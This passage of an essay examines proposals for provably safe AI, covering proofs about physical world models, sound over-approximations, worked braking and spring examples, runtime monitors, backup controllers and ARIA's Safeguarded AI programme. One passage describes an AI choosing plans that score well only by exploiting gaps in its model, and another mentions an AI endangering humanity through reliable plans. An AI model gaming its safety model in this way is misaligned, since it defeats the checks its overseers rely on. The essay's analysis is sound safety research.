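
### Bridges, springs and a Mars landing

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argued that people can prove things only about systems of symbols, so a proof about a machine in the physical world would cover at best a rough approximation of its behaviour over a short period. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, for example, engineers used formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) to check the lander's software for bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

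Dickson also thinks that the worst dangers are too complicated to model. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating several years of its effects on a whole human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Omohundro, who wants safety proofs to rest on physical models, replied that engineers already predict how physical things behave over long periods. The world has about five million bridges, many of them centuries old. Engineers design new bridges with rules based on equations, measurements of materials and knowledge of where the equations apply. Omohundro would write these rules in a proof language such as Lean, so that a computer could prove that a design follows them. Better theory has helped make bridges safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that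 about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate has since fallen below 0.4 per cent.

Bridges show that an approximate model can justify confidence for much longer than Dickson allows. But Omohundro's proof would show only that a design follows the rules. The evidence that bridges built to those rules stay up comes from experiments and from the record of earlier bridges, including those that fell. Omohundro brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers, killing six people. A proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have shown that it could survive the collision.

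Habryka objected that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule but exploits something the rules leave out. An AI system could do the same without hostile intent. If it searches millions of plans for the one that scores best in a model, it may choose a plan that scores well only because the model leaves something out. The model could therefore be wrong more often about the chosen plans than about ordinary ones.

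Omohundro also pointed out that a proof does not require a simulation. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys

m × acceleration = −k × x

where m is the mass, x is the distance from the resting position and k is the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where v is the speed. Neither term can be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). A weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of half a joule will never be more than 10 centimetres from its resting position, however long it bounces. Nobody has to know where it started or calculate its path. The same kind of argument limits how high a frictionless double pendulum can swing, even though its motion can be chaotic.

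This answers Dickson's point about short periods, but only while nothing adds energy. If someone pushes the weight, it can go further. Another participant in the debate doubted that such neat laws exist for neural networks the size of a brain. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems would probably be hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could still keep their behaviour within proven limits.

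### Sound rather than exact

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), asked what a proof about a model guarantees, since every model is wrong to some extent. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered that the model has to be sound but does not have to be exact. She means a sound over-approximation, which allows every behaviour the real system can show and usually others too. For example, a model that specifies only that a machine stays below 50 degrees is sound if the machine does stay below 50, even though the model doesn't give the actual temperature. An action that is safe for every behaviour the model allows must be safe for the real behaviour, which is one of them.

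A braking car is a simple example. On a level road, with brakes that act at once, the stopping distance is

distance = speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8)

in metres, with the speed in metres per second. Friction here is the greatest braking force the tyres can get from the road, divided by the car's weight. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the model allows any friction from 0.5 to 0.8. The car then stops in 25 to 41 metres. A gap of 41 metres is safe for every value in the range, and nobody has to know which value is the true one.

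On ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs about 204 metres to stop. After 41 metres it would still be travelling at about 64 kilometres per hour. The proof contains no mistake, but it does not apply here because the model did not include ice.

More precise measurements would not have prevented this. If engineers found that the dry road's friction was between 0.60 and 0.62, they could reduce the gap to 34 metres, which would be even less safe on ice. A proof of this kind requires a model that covers everything that could make the action unsafe, not one that can be made as accurate as we like. The model may leave out a factor entirely rather than contain a badly measured number. For example, a 5 per cent downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance at a friction of 0.5 to about 45 metres, and each tenth of a second before the brakes act adds another 2 metres.

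Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The world model would allow a range of actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities to them, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. For instance, a warehouse model could let people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, though the proof would then not cover anyone who runs. If the robot can stop within half a second, a person can come at most a metre closer in that time, so the robot needs a metre of clearance on top of its own stopping distance.

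In the earlier formula for total risk, a proof can reduce the term for a sound model to zero but does not change the term for an unsound one. Evidence that the model covers the real conditions has to come from outside the proof. If engineers measured the friction at 3,000 randomly chosen times and places on the car's routes and never found it below 0.5, then by the rule of three, friction could still be lower in up to 0.1 per cent of cases.

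Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because a reviewer who reads that a model assumes "friction from 0.5 to 0.8" can ask about ice. But a long trial on real roads may include ice even if nobody thought of it.

### Bounds too wide to be useful

If the engineers extended the range of friction down to 0.1, the model would cover more conditions, but few people would want the car. It would have to keep a gap of 204 metres at 20 metres per second. If it kept the 41-metre gap, it could never exceed 32 kilometres per hour, even on a dry road in summer.

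Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the proposal but does not accept its main claims, thinks the approach will fail because of this problem. He does not believe anyone can build a model of an open setting that is loose enough to be sound but tight enough to prove anything useful. He also complains that advocates have simple, closed settings in mind when they argue that the method can work, but near-future general AI when they argue that the world needs it.

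Ammann's answer to Dickson about viruses is a good test of this dispute. She agrees that predicting exactly how often a patient will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But showing that a virus cannot enter human cells would be enough to guarantee that it cannot infect people. A computer would check whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius, so nobody would have to simulate a whole body.

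Ammann accepts that such a check would reject some helpful gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to get into cells. Many useful drugs also bind to proteins on the surface of cells. She would therefore prepare antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein and block only the sequences for which no antibody works. This would let more useful products through, but safety would also depend on making the right antibody and getting it to patients in time. She says the whole scheme is too hard for current technology.

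The simple version of the check would also miss some dangers. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar called sialic acid on cell surfaces, so a check based on a model of only the proteins, without their attached sugars, could pass influenza as safe. Some bacterial toxins kill cells by making holes in them from outside, without any virus entering. Biologists know about both mechanisms and could add them to the check, but there may be others they don't know about. Ammann is right that a guarantee would not require a simulated body, but her example does not answer Hatfield-Dodds, because the check would block useful products while still missing some harmful ones.

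Omohundro's plan for machines that make DNA is more modest. A machine would refuse any sequence that a biosafety board had not approved with a digital signature. People would make the biological judgement, and the proof would only have to show that nobody can get round the signature check. This seems much more achievable, but it still relies on a physical model. As Dickson points out, a buyer would need to know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. This cannot happen in a model of the chip's digital logic, so a proof that used only that model would not rule it out in the real chip.

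### Monitoring, short horizons and backup controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking during operation whether the model still fits the world. If it doesn't, the system can shut down or hand over to a simpler backup. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. I think this is too harsh, since the guarantee holds only if the model fits the world, and monitoring checks whether it does.

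A monitor has to detect the problem early enough for the system to respond. If the car first detects the ice when it brakes 41 metres from an obstacle, it is too late to stop before hitting it. The car would need an earlier sign, such as the air temperature or a slight slip of the wheels, and its designers would need to know how reliably that sign indicates low friction.

The verifier can also approve the system for a limited time, after which the system must stop or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each proof then starts from fresh measurements and covers a shorter horizon, so the errors described earlier have less time to build up. But the car can still meet ice during any of these periods, and the model must correctly predict that stopping is safe.

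Ammann describes a design that includes a backup controller, so the proof only has to cover the next two steps. The main controller may take any action as long as the backup could still bring the system to safety. Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards an obstacle at a steady 20 metres per second, and the backup can only brake. The car needs about 40 metres to stop, and it travels 2 metres in each step of a tenth of a second. With 45 metres left, two more steps would leave 41, so the network keeps control. With 43 metres left, two more steps would leave only 39, so the backup brakes after one more step.

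The model must be right about the next two steps, the distance to the obstacle, and the backup's braking, but nobody has to predict what the network would do later in the journey. On ice, the backup would hit the obstacle too. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup to rely on weaker assumptions about the environment than the main system does. A backup that allowed for ice would have to take control 204 metres from the obstacle.

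Measuring the distance may itself require AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and prefer to surround AI components with layers of simpler guards. They admit that this is difficult where a guard has to recognise things such as other vehicles. If the car's vision system misses a pedestrian, the verifier may produce a correct proof that the car is safe, but only for an empty road. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several different kinds of guard, which helps unless they all miss the same things, as the two smart-home simulators did.

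### Systems that suit the method

Ammann says the approach works best in areas that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate, such as electricity grids, supply chains and industrial research. She thinks it is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and for outcomes that depend on what particular people do, unless their differences average out.

Chaos makes a sound model less useful as its predictions extend further ahead. A sound model of the fish pond would soon have to allow almost any population, so it would not help predict the number of fish. Grids and robots are less affected, because controllers keep correcting them.

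Dalrymple and colleagues give another reply to the worry that the world is too complex or chaotic to model. They argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, the world must be predictable enough to model. This reply is weak because the AI would need only one plan that works and could adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every course of events that the specification rules out.

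### Demonstrations by late 2026

Some proofs about physical systems are older than the proposal. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified part of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Their model assumed that the aircraft would respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. They used simulations to study problems the proof had revealed.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out to show that AI could control machines and infrastructure under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine UK teams received funding to develop such guarantees for safety-critical uses.

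The programme then dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the work and put more effort into general tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems from hackers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later cancelled its second call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The existing projects would run to their planned end, and eight new ones received £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure.

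ARIA made the change because AI was progressing quickly and the threat of cyberattacks was urgent, so it is not evidence that physical world models had failed. It does mean that fewer people are testing them. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, the main demonstrations are still to come.

The best real-world test that Ammann cites comes from HACMS, an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified software held up when teams of hackers attacked it on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The attacks severely tested the proofs about software, but they did not test a model of how the helicopter flies.

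One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies to build and test AI tools. As of November 2026, ARIA's account of the programme included no tests of a world model against a real system, though individual teams may have run some. To do such a test, a team would run the real system and record whether it ever does something the model rules out, since a single confirmed case would show that the model is not sound.
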